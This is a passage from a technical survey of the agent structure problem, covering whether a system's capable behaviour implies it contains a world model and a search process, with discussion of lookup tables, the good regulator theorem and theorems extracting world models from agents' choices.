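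McDermott and Garrabrant could agree on the history of such a table and still disagree about whether it has the architecture of the program it came from. One good reason to say it doesn't is that the table has lost the part of the program that accepted a goal. You can give the original planner a new destination by changing one entry, and it will work out new actions. To do the same with the table, you have to rewrite the rows, and you need a planner to work out what to write.

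*Behaviorism and psychologism* makes the opposite reply to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. For the robot, at least, a long enough test does reveal the architecture, because at step 21 the planner carries on as before, while the 20-step table has no row to look up.

### Storing the answers or running the search

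A table is the most wasteful way to store answers, so it is fairer to compare running a search with storing its results as compactly as possible. Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, another agent foundations researcher, discussed this comparison for *minimal circuits*. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates that an input passes through once, and a minimal circuit is the smallest one that gives the right outputs.

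Demski first thought that a minimal circuit would never search and would do something closer to memorising the results of a search, with some compression. Kosoy pointed out that a circuit can reproduce t steps of any computation with about t² gates, often far fewer than it would need to store every answer. Demski then proposed that the minimal circuit runs the search if the search's running time grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the input, and memorises the results if it grows faster.

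A 20-bit input has 2²⁰ possible values, so a circuit that stores every answer must hold 1,048,576 of them. By Kosoy's formula, a search that takes 1,024 steps also needs about 1,048,576 gates, so the two circuits are the same size, ignoring constant factors. (Smaller constructions use roughly t × log₂ t gates for a search of t steps, so the search can run for about 65,000 steps before its circuit reaches that size.) With a 100-bit input, the sizes are equal by Kosoy's formula when the search takes 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion. A robot's camera produces far more than 100 bits, so for most realistic tasks a circuit that runs the search is smaller than one that stores every answer.

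However, a circuit could also use a rule of thumb, such as wall following, which is smaller than either a search or a table. Where such a rule exists, the minimal circuit presumably uses it. The argument therefore shows that small size works against memorising, but not that it favours planning. Engineers have since trained networks to reproduce the results of a chess program's search in a single pass, so it is possible to check what at least some networks do.

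### Steering things far away

John Wentworth's 2022 version, for which Thomas Kwa offered a prize, drops the causal history and is about the system itself. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* supposes that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. The probability that it contains a world model and a search process should then approach 1 as the system gets larger or optimises harder. Kwa's announcement had left out "robustly", and Wentworth restored it after a commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that it was needed.

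Ruthenis also gave an informal argument for the claim. To control something far away, a system has to control the chain of causes that leads there and cancel other influences on the target. Both require it to predict the world, and any internal process that does this is a world model. If the system also keeps meeting unfamiliar disturbances, it needs a general way to extract solutions from that model. Ruthenis had in mind a thermostat that keeps a room warm while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it, a problem that an ordinary thermostat doesn't face.

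Wentworth describes search by how it connects to the rest of the system, with only the goal and the plan passing between them. In a satnav, the destination goes in and the route comes out. If you replaced the route finder with a different one that returned the same routes, the rest of the device would work as before. In statistical terms, the goal and the plan form a *Markov blanket*, which means that once you know them, you learn nothing more about the rest of the system from the inner workings of the search. Wentworth allows for random noise, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the search process, as long as it doesn't carry useful information across the boundary.

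He is less sure about the world model's interface. The model takes in observations, and the search process must be able to query it, but the form of those queries is "a wide-open question". The goal probably has to refer to things in the model too, as a destination refers to a point on a map.

This modular picture makes the conclusion much stronger than the claim that information about the world exists somewhere in the system. It is also why Wentworth gives no credit to results, including the Good Regulator theorem of 1970, that show only that a system behaves as if it had a model.

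Wentworth would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world and can handle hidden facts and enormous numbers of possible states, but a disproof has to work for every such framework. He expected people to attempt a disproof using *Rice's theorem*, which says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Garrabrant had also worried about this theorem, though he hoped that probabilities and causal history might offer a way round it. Wentworth answers that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. The theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, and a claim about trained networks in a physical world doesn't need one.

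### A bomb, a germ, a hacker and a species

Alex Flint asked whether a single counterexample, a system that steers distant things without a model or a plan, would be enough. In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth said that it could be in principle, but that he might instead decide the problem description had left something out. Flint then offered four candidates, without claiming that any of them settled the matter.

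A nuclear bomb reliably changes everything for miles around. But it leaves disorder, and another commenter, Eigil Rischel, observed that disordered states make up a large share of the possible states. Adam Jermyn suggested a further requirement, that the system's actions must depend on the starting situation, whereas a bomb does the same thing wherever it goes off.

A black hole, which a commenter called Shmi proposed, is harder to exclude. It draws matter into a small region, its pull on each object depends on the object's position, and hardly anything can stop it. Retargetability, the measure from Flint's work on optimising systems, might distinguish it from an agent, since no tiny change to a black hole would make it gather matter somewhere else.

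Flint's second candidate was a virus that makes a whole population cough. Jermyn answered that a virus that doesn't evolve can't do this robustly, because people become immune or invent vaccines. If the virus does evolve, it belongs with the evolving species discussed below.

The third was a hacker's program. Suppose someone discovers an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system and sets a computer to wait 24 hours, then break into as many machines as it can. From outside, the computer appears to be carrying out a takeover, but it has no world model and makes no plans. Jermyn replied that it succeeds only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another one. Rischel argued that almost no possible state of a computer includes such a program, so to explain why this one does, you have to include the hacker, who has a world model. Flint objected that almost no possible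 arrangement of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen atoms is a hacker, either. The attack program is much simpler than a person, so it would be more likely to form by chance.

Rischel's reply repeats Garrabrant's appeal to causal history, which saves the longer conjecture but not Wentworth's. Jermyn's reply helps Wentworth's conjecture more because it tightens the premise and leaves out the hacker.

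The fourth candidate, which Jermyn found the most confusing, was a species that spreads from where it originated and changes every environment it reaches. The animals' DNA fits the world they live in, so natural selection has a model of sorts, and it also has a very short-sighted kind of planning. But he thought both descriptions needed so many caveats that the concepts themselves might be wrong.

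Flint agreed and gave an artificial example. A computer sends out simple robots each day, keeps the ones that gathered the most of some resource, and sends out more like them the next day. It is hard to say where the world model and the planner are in this system. In a second version, the computer also collects video from the robots, trains a program to predict how well any robot design would do, and searches for designs with high predicted scores. The predictor is plainly a world model and the search is planning, yet the engineers added them only to make the original process faster. Flint suspected that this clean division between model and planner is just one way to organise information for action, and that nature may use others.

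Each reply to these candidates adds a condition to the premise. The system must respond to its situation, and it must keep succeeding when someone opposes it in a new way. These conditions make the conclusion more believable, but fewer systems meet the premise, and no finite set of tests can establish that a system does. If the premise eventually required a system to find solutions to any new problem, it would come close to assuming search, which is the cheat Garrabrant warned about.

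An agent-like architecture doesn't guarantee agent-like behaviour, either. Flint pointed out that a general modelling and planning algorithm running on a home computer with sensors and motors attached will do almost nothing of interest, because it is far too slow.

### Modelling and planning in one loop

Flint's other challenge was to Wentworth's conclusion. It uses the program that keeps adjusting a draft plan to suit randomly sampled worlds.

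Say the plan is how many minutes to allow for delays on the way to the airport. In one possible world the road is clear and the best allowance is 10 minutes. In the other there are roadworks and the best allowance is 20. This morning's observations fit the clear road four times as well as they fit roadworks, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A conventional agent would first form the belief that there is an 80 per cent chance of a clear road, and then choose the plan with the smallest expected squared error, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 minutes.

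Suppose Flint's program starts with a plan of 0 minutes. In each round, it moves the plan a tenth of the way towards 10, weighted by 0.8, and a tenth of the way towards 20, weighted by 0.2. The first round adds 0.8 + 0.4, giving 1.2 minutes. The second gives 2.28, and the plan gradually approaches 12. When the program samples a world, it calculates how well that world fits, uses the result for one adjustment and discards it. It never stores the belief that the road is probably clear.

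Flint concluded that the best agents can't all be neatly divided into parts, because every neatly divided agent has a tangled counterpart that eventually reaches the same plan. But the tangled version needs extra computation, which an agent may not have time for. Flint recognised this too, and said it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

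The construction is also weaker evidence against a looser version of the claim. The program can still generate possible worlds, check them against the evidence and improve a plan. It has all the information that a world model would contain, but spread over many rounds rather than held in one place. It lacks only Wentworth's narrow interface. A researcher who looked inside the program for a separate beliefs module wouldn't find one, but would be wrong to conclude that the program wasn't modelling the world.

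### Altair's attempt to make it mathematics

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a quantitative one. It starts from a policy and an environment that take turns exchanging actions and observations. The policy receives only the observations, but its performance depends on the state of the environment.

The next element is a class of all the environments the policy might face. The class has to be varied, because a wall follower would get a perfect record if the class contained only mazes without loops. There is also a class of policies, which must include lookup tables, ideal agents and everything in between. Altair needs a description of each policy that records how it works as well as what it does, since otherwise there would be no structure to measure.

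You then run every policy in every environment for t steps and give each policy one performance score. The natural choice is expected utility, which averages how good the resulting states are, with more weight on more likely environments. Scoring policies this way doesn't assume that they maximise anything themselves, since a policy could score well by following rules that have nothing to do with expected utility.

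Altair next discards the policies whose scores fall short of the ideal by more than a set amount, here called ε. A policy can do only so many things in t steps, so if he kept raising a minimum score instead, eventually no policy would qualify.

This would not rule out lookup tables, so he also limits the length of a policy's description to L bits. If a table's behaviour has a pattern, a shorter program may produce the same behaviour, and that program's structure is whatever made the compression possible. Very short programs are limited in what they can do, so L must stay above L*, the length of a true agent's description.

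Finally, let A(π) be the *degree of agent structure* in a policy π, say 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. Altair would like to find a function g that guarantees a minimum:

A(π) ≥ g(t, ε, L) for every policy π that passes both filters

The function g would give the least agent structure a trained model could have, given its size, how long it ran and how well it did. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy this but be useless. The hope is that g approaches 1 as t grows, ε shrinks to zero and L falls towards L*.

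The result may depend on how the three quantities change together. With a size limit of one megabyte, a table for the robot with four observations and four actions fits only for tests of up to 10 steps. But if the size limit quadruples with each extra step, the table fits however long the test runs. Altair allows that the result may hold only when the limits are taken in a particular order, or that some policies may reach perfect performance with no agent structure.

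None of this is a conjecture yet, because it isn't precise enough to be true or false. Altair says what kind of thing each object is, such as a function that takes a policy and returns a number, but he doesn't define the environment class, the policy class or the performance measure. The largest gap is the definition of A, as Flint's airport program shows. The program could pass both filters, because it has a short description and gets the right answer in the long run, and Altair limits description length but not computing time. If A gives high scores only to policies with neatly separated parts, the program would be a counterexample, but if A gives high scores to modelling and planning in any form, it would be a success for the theory.

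Altair lists weaker and stronger claims that someone might prove instead. One is that every policy that does better than average has at least some agent structure. Another is that the only perfect policy is an agent, and a third is that no general procedure can determine whether a policy has agent structure. Another option is to drop the limit on length and keep enlarging the class of environments, since any finite table will eventually lack a row for some history.

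### What a size limit can rule out

Members of the team tested parts of the programme on small cases. In *when does external behaviour imply interal structure* (2024), Tyler Tracy considered a program that adds two numbers of up to ten digits. A lookup table would need 10²⁰ entries, while the method children learn at school fits in a few lines, so a short program that adds correctly isn't a lookup table. A program that must repeat the last number it saw needs some memory.

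In Tracy's example, one button moves a counter up and another moves it down, but which does which varies from run to run. A reasonably small program that always brings the counter to the same value has to remember what the buttons did. It can then follow a fixed rule, pressing "up" when the counter is below the target and "down" when it is above. The program steers reliably from any starting point, and Tracy's test establishes that it has memory, but it does no search, so in Demski's terms it is a controller. A theorem meant to prove that a system uses search will need environments in which rules like this fail.

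A commenter objected more generally that you can't infer a system's structure from its behaviour without assuming something about the inside. If a box has a red button and a wire that carries current when you press it, the box may contain a simple switch, or it may contain a radio that signals to a nearby receiver, where a second circuit does some computations and sends back a signal to close the first circuit. Tracy replied that you can measure more than the output, such as the delay before the current starts. But a limit on program length is still an assumption about the inside.

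In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood, another member of the team, worked out what follows from the assumption. He defined a lookup table as a program that stores some representation of every input and output and searches through them, and he allowed for the best possible compression. A table that covers k inputs, with all its entries different, needs at least 2k × log₂(2k) bits. For 1,000 inputs that is about 21,900 bits, or less than three kilobytes. A shorter program that gets all 1,000 answers right is not a lookup table in Harwood's sense. It could still go wrong on the next input, so it may not be computing the function you think it is.

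Harwood calls the result a "very weak" theorem of its kind, and for agents it is weaker than the formula suggests. By his method, the robot's 1.5-trillion-row table would need about 44 bits a row, because his tables store the histories as well as the actions. A bare list of actions in a fixed order needs only 2 bits a row, and his bound doesn't cover it. A commenter suggested counting the distinct outputs, which would give a safer minimum for tables that find their rows by calculation. Harwood agreed that this is the relevant number for ruling out tables anywhere in the program. But a robot with four actions has only four distinct outputs, and almost any program has room for a four-row table.

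Most programs combine lookup tables with computation. For example, a program can square the last digit of a number by working out the digit and looking up its square in a list of ten. Harwood counts this as really computing the function, because the program uses something true about the function and works for numbers of any length. One commenter thought that the choice between a table and an algorithm rarely matters as much as the choice of algorithm. That seems right for the question about agents, because excluding the table still leaves both the wall follower and the planner as candidates.

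### Work in 2025 and 2026

The group has since spent much of its effort on world models. *Our Writings*, its list of publications, includes a version of the Good Regulator theorem for a regulator with imperfect information about its environment, and explanations of a related result from control theory. Outside the group, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds results about memory and modularity. Unlike Garrabrant's question, these theorems have precise premises, but a world model is only one of the parts Wentworth and Altair hope to find.

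Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* still describes the whole claim as a "pre-formal conjecture", and sets out the consequences of either answer. If the claim is mostly true, engineers could use the performance figures they already record in training to calculate a minimum for how agent-like a system is. If it is false, systems can do well across a wide range of environments without being agents. Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous, and hopes they would reduce the commercial pressure to build agents. They would not necessarily be safe, however, since the hacker's program in Flint's example breaks into every computer it can reach without having a world model or making plans.

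## What has been proved about what a capable agent must contain?

Researchers have proved more about the world model than about any other part an agent is supposed to have. This work goes back to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Both worked in cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of its words, we could conclude that a machine had a world model just from seeing it regulate something well.

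### The good regulator theorem

Imagine a greenhouse with a heater that has several settings. The weather outside is cold, mild or hot, and the temperature inside depends on both the weather and the setting. Conant and Ashby scored a regulator by the entropy of the result, which measures how unpredictable the result is. The entropy is zero if the greenhouse always stays at one temperature. (By this measure, a heater that holds the greenhouse at a steady 45 degrees and kills every plant is a perfect regulator.)

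Suppose the greenhouse stays at 20 degrees if the heater is on high in cold weather, low in mild weather and off in hot weather. If two different settings gave 20 degrees in mild weather, a regulator could switch between them at random and do just as well. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex. The remaining regulators have exactly one setting for each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby called this pairing of weather with settings a model. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem as saying that the simplest of the optimal regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, the regulator is a simplified copy of the system, in which several states of the system may share one state of the regulator.

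If the greenhouse is replaced with a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees all year as long as its door is shut, the best regulator keeps the door shut whatever the weather. This rule still assigns an action to each kind of weather, although the action is always the same, so a brick that holds the door shut counts as a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's standard.

*General agents contain world models*, the 2025 paper by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes this objection. The 1970 proof establishes, under strong assumptions, only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and Richens and colleagues do not count that as meaningful evidence of a model. The original theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a heater, for example, could measure the weather directly and would not need to predict it.

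In 2021 John Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator has to store information before learning what the information is for. For example, a gardener might read a barometer in the morning, write a note, and learn only in the evening which crop needs protecting. Tomatoes need a cover if the chance of frost is above 10 per cent, and cabbages if it is above 50 per cent. If the crop is always tomatoes, the gardener need only write "cover" or "don't cover". But if there are enough crops with different limits, any two chances of frost require different decisions about at least one crop. The gardener then has to record the chance of frost itself, and a constant note no longer works because no single decision is right for every crop.

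Control theorists have a separate result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham formalised in 1976. People usually summarise it as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, though according to a summary in *Our Writings*, "every word needs a footnote" in that claim. For example, suppose a car's cruise control adds 100 newtons of force for every kilometre per hour that the car is below its set speed. The controller adds force only when there is an error, so on a hill that takes an extra 200 newtons, the car settles at 2 km/h below its set speed.

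A better controller keeps a running total of the error and adds force in proportion to the total. The total grows until the car reaches the set speed, then stays at the value that supplies 200 newtons. Like the slope, this stored number remains constant until something changes it. If the road rose and fell in regular waves, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency. Unlike the 1970 theorem, this principle concerns the controller's internal machinery. But it covers only controllers that cancel a particular kind of disturbance exactly, and the "model" may be a single number.

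### Reading a model into a doorstop

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, including those that can't see their whole environment. They did this by changing the definition of a model. Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can assign beliefs to its internal states so that the beliefs change sensibly as new readings arrive.

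Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and a thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19. Once this cycle is running, the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. A person who held the "on" belief and ran the heater for one step would expect 20 or 21. If the thermometer then read 21, the person would believe it was 21, which fits the "off" belief. If it read 20, the person would know the exact temperature, but the thermostat's assigned belief would still be "19 or 20". That belief is less precise but true, and Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting.

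They proved that an observer can always find such an interpretation if the regulator can keep things within the desired range from at least one starting point. The proof applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. The observer assigns it a single unchanging belief, roughly that the door is somewhere it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call that model trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designers should always begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues don't draw that conclusion from their own theorem, because the model belongs as much to the observer as to the regulator.

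Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, make the same point with Braitenberg vehicles, simple robots whose sensors connect almost directly to their motors. Such a robot can steer towards a lamp as if hunting it, but the model is in the observer's description, not in the wiring. Horibe and Suzuki contrast this with the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for using oxygen when its surroundings get warmer, before the oxygen runs out. This link exists in the bacterium regardless of who is watching, and the bacteria can evolve to weaken it when warmth stops predicting low oxygen.

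These results are of very little use to safety researchers, because a theorem that even a doorstop satisfies can't be used to tell a planner from a rule of thumb. Wentworth's gardener example suggests that we could address this by requiring success at many different tasks.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues did this in 2025. Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state s the agent has at least two actions to choose from, and action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability Pₛₛ′(a), or P for short. The agent always sees its current state, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates, P̂, of all these probabilities.

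A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each sub-goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

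The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and a history as input. Its *failure rate* δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve some goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n.

You can extract a probability from an agent by giving it an either-or goal and looking only at its first action. Suppose a robot opens a stiff door on 30 per cent of its pushes, and you want to find that number. You tell the robot either to press a green button and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or to press a red button and then open it more than k times. The robot has to push ten times either way and can't influence how many pushes work, so the only decision that matters is which button to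 press.

| Limit k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

An agent that always chooses the better button switches from red to green when k reaches 3, so the estimate is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. This is exact only because the true figure is a whole number of tenths. An agent with δ = 0.1 must also switch at 3. When k is 2, for example, it must succeed at least 56 per cent of the time, and pressing green would succeed only 38 per cent of the time. If δ is 0.5, the agent could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

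The same reasoning gives a general limit on the error. In m pushes, the average number of openings is mP and the standard deviation is √(mP(1−P)). An agent with failure rate δ can switch at some number k* only if the chance of k* or more openings and the chance of k* or fewer are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). A standard inequality, due to Chebyshev, caps the chance of landing t or more standard deviations above the average at 1/(1+t²), and likewise below it. Together these imply that t² is at most 1/(1−δ), so k* is within √(mP(1−P)/(1−δ)) of the average. Dividing by m gives the error in the estimate. Each push takes two sub-goals, reaching the door to push it and then getting the required result, and the button takes one more. So n = 2m + 1, and the bound becomes

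|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 500 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.02 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the possible success rate, but if it can do that well on goals 500 steps deep, its choices still reveal the probability to within 0.10. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability. When P is 0.01 and n is 50, the error can be twice the probability. If a bridge gives way once in every hundred crossings, the agent's choices may be consistent with an estimate of three in a hundred or of never. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 here, with the same failure rate, would require an n of about 22,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn about unlikely transitions,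 but a safety engineer may be worried about exactly those transitions.

The theorem's assumption covers every goal of depth n, but for each probability the proof uses only a small family of either-or goals. Each of those goals is still elaborate. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of successes and failures.

### An experiment with agents that already had models

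Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount, and then recovered a model from each agent's choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth further reduced the error only slightly, to 0.031 at depth 600 for the agents trained on 10,000 steps.

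Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for using it on real systems, which are usually very good at some tasks and very bad at others.

But every agent in the experiment already had a world model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its exploration and then planned with those estimates. The experiment shows that the extraction algorithm can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would end up with one.

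### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent is *myopic* if it only has to get the next step right. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no limit on any transition probability. Suppose a robot always tries the left-hand door when you tell it to leave the room in one step. That choice is the best one if the left door opens 90 per cent of the time and the right door 80 per cent, if the figures are 2 and 1 per cent, or if they are equal at any value. You therefore can't work out from the robot's choice how often either door opens.

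Aran Nayebi, who proved related theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, sees the same weakness in the 1970 theorem. A constant policy can be good enough when only the immediate result matters, but it fails once a task takes several coordinated steps.

A policy can carry information about the world without determining any single transition probability. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They imagine someone who does not know the transition probabilities and then learns which policy earns the most reward. At the start, every action is equally likely to be best in a given state. If there are N states and m actions, there are mᴺ possible policies, so learning the best one provides N × log₂ m bits. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Fully describing the same environment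 takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

This result requires success at only one task, and it holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. It also suggests that a system that does one task perfectly may have learned only a small part of what there is to know about its surroundings. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the system represents what it has learned.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

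The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never act at random and always see the true state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions. An agent that can act at random could toss a coin to choose between the red and green buttons. Whichever button was better, the coin would give at least half the best possible success rate, so the choices of an agent with δ = 0.5 might reveal nothing. Cifuentes proved that the probabilities can still be recovered when δ is below 0.5, though less precisely. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, the new bound on the error is 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that doesn't act at random.

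Cifuentes also found much simpler goals that work for agents that don't act at random. You ask the robot either to open the door on the first push or to fail several times in a row, instead of using a goal like "at most three in ten". With the stiff door, one success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.343, and four failures in a row 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. Those two choices alone show that the probability of success is between about 0.276 and 0.318. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

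The extension to agents with a limited view is weaker than it sounds. The agent sees only observations, but the goals still refer to the true states. In the proof, the best policy presses a button and then moves at random until it has made the required number of attempts. It may achieve the goal without any sign that it has. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that the agent only needs to know which outcome is more likely under random movement. If the goals referred to observations, and all states looked the same, we could learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Cifuentes also suspects that the theorem might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

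Nayebi's approach to hidden states is more informative about what is inside the agent, because it concerns memory. Suppose a robot stands in front of one of two doors that look identical. A push opens the first door 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent of the time, and the robot can tell which door it is facing only from the route it took. It must bet on whether the door will open. If its memory is the same after both routes, it has to bet the same way at both doors. Betting on "open" is the best choice at the first door, but at the second it wins 20 per cent of the time, while the other bet would win 80 per cent. The shortfall is 0 at the first door and 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 at the second, which averages 0.375. An agent with a smaller average shortfall must have a memory that distinguishes the two routes.

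This is one of the few results in the area that directly constrain the internal state. It also requires good performance only on average, rather than on every goal, and it allows random policies. What the internal state must contain depends entirely on the tests. If no bet depends on which route the robot took, the robot doesn't need to remember the route. The theorem also doesn't specify how the memory works, so a stored copy of the whole history would satisfy it.

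Other work questions whether any real agent could meet the original premise, because small shortfalls build up over long tasks. An agent that is 1 per cent less likely than the best policy to complete each sub-goal has only 37 per cent of the best policy's success rate after a hundred of them. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that no imperfect agent that never acts at random and looks only at the current state and the goal can keep a fixed failure rate below 1 on goals of unlimited depth. The paper proposes testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, since an agent can succeed at a task while being wrong about parts of the world that the task never involves. However, its certification algorithm takes the true probability of the transition as an input, so by itself it can certify an agent's knowledge only where the tester already knows that probability.

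*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that agents that follow instructions in ordinary language must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to what users want. In tests on tabletop robot tasks, searching with partial models considered fewer options and earned higher rewards than searching with full ones. So the general theorem is best read as describing an ideal. The defensible claim about real agents is that they must have information about whatever parts of the world their successes depend on.

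### Knowing what causes what

The transition probabilities describe what happens after each action, but they don't settle every question about causes. If a boiler's pressure and gauge reading always change together, an agent that works only with that boiler can predict both without representing which one drives the other. But if somebody jams the gauge, the agent needs to know that the pressure is still changing.

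In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about this second kind of challenge. It applies to an agent that has a known objective and keeps performing well when someone intervenes on its surroundings in many ways. The agent's decisions in all these altered environments are enough to recover an approximate causal model, which records what influences what. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

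Even perfect transition probabilities leave some causal questions unanswered. An agent may know that a push opens the stiff door 30 per cent of the time and a kick 60 per cent. After a push has failed, it can't tell from these figures whether a kick would have worked instead, because that depends on whether pushes and kicks fail for the same reasons. Nayebi proved that knowledge of what would have happened can't in general be recovered, even from an agent that is perfect on all the test goals.

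*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, points out two further gaps in the 2024 theorem. The extraction relies on unlimited, exact queries to the agent's policy. It also produces a model in a particular set of variables, and it is unclear whose variables they are. The person running the extraction might describe the boiler by its pressure and temperature, while the agent, if it represents the boiler internally at all, might use quite different variables.

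### What "contain" means

Suppose someone copied every choice of a capable agent into a lookup table, with a row for each combination of history and goal. For every either-or goal, the table would give the same first action as the agent, so the algorithm would extract the same probabilities from it, and the table would contain a world model in the sense that Richens and colleagues use. The table would be enormous, but the proof does not depend on its size.

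A printed tide table is a more familiar example. Successive high tides at many ports come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, and from this you can work out that the Moon takes about 24 hours and 50 minutes to return to the same place in the sky. The table contains this information but doesn't simulate the Moon. You do the reasoning that gets from the tide times to the Moon's motion, just as the extraction algorithm does the reasoning that gets from a switch between two buttons to a probability.

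Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The survey for mathematicians makes the same reservation about the 2024 theorem, which does not establish whether or how the model is represented inside the agent.

They also make a stronger claim about neural networks, arguing that because a network's activations determine its actions, the activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model. This is true only of the activations for many different inputs taken together. While the network processes a single either-or goal, its activations need only determine which button to press. Finding the figure of 0.3 took several goals with different limits, and the proof doesn't require that figure to be present while the network handles any one of them, so a probe might not find it there. Richens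 and colleagues note that the reverse can also happen, because if an agent has a good model but plans badly, a probe may find a model that the extraction method misses.

The difference matters for an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent machines could do without explicit internal representations because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as evidence that general agents cannot be built without learning a model. But a robot could have no explicit representations even if an outsider could recover a great deal about the world from its choices. Harwood and colleagues similarly observe that Brooks's argument leaves room for implicit models. The theorem does rule out a capable general agent whose policy reflects nothing about how its environment works, but that is much less surprising. To show that an agent uses a model,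 researchers would have to find it inside the agent, change it, and see whether the agent's actions changed to match.

Richens and colleagues hope that extracted models will help people check the plans of agents in environments they don't understand well. But the error bound depends on δ, which compares the agent with the best possible policy, and people don't know how well that policy would do in an environment they don't understand. They could observe how often the agent succeeds, but they would need some other reason to believe that δ was small.

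The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the model from a policy and a goal, so the goal must be known in advance. The proof assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives. They also offer a variation in which the agent need only act consistently with its own model, which may be wrong, and the algorithm recovers that model instead of the true probabilities. But this version still assumes that the agent pursues the goal it was given. If an agent pressed the red button because it had some other aim, the algorithm would treat the choice as evidence about the door.

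## Can behaviour alone show that a system pursues a goal?

Richens and colleagues could recover a world model from an agent's choices only because they already knew the agent's goal. Nobody can be sure what goal a trained network has, or whether it has one, so researchers have also tried to infer goals from behaviour. Most of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that to be an agent is to be a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by treating it as one.

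### The intentional stance

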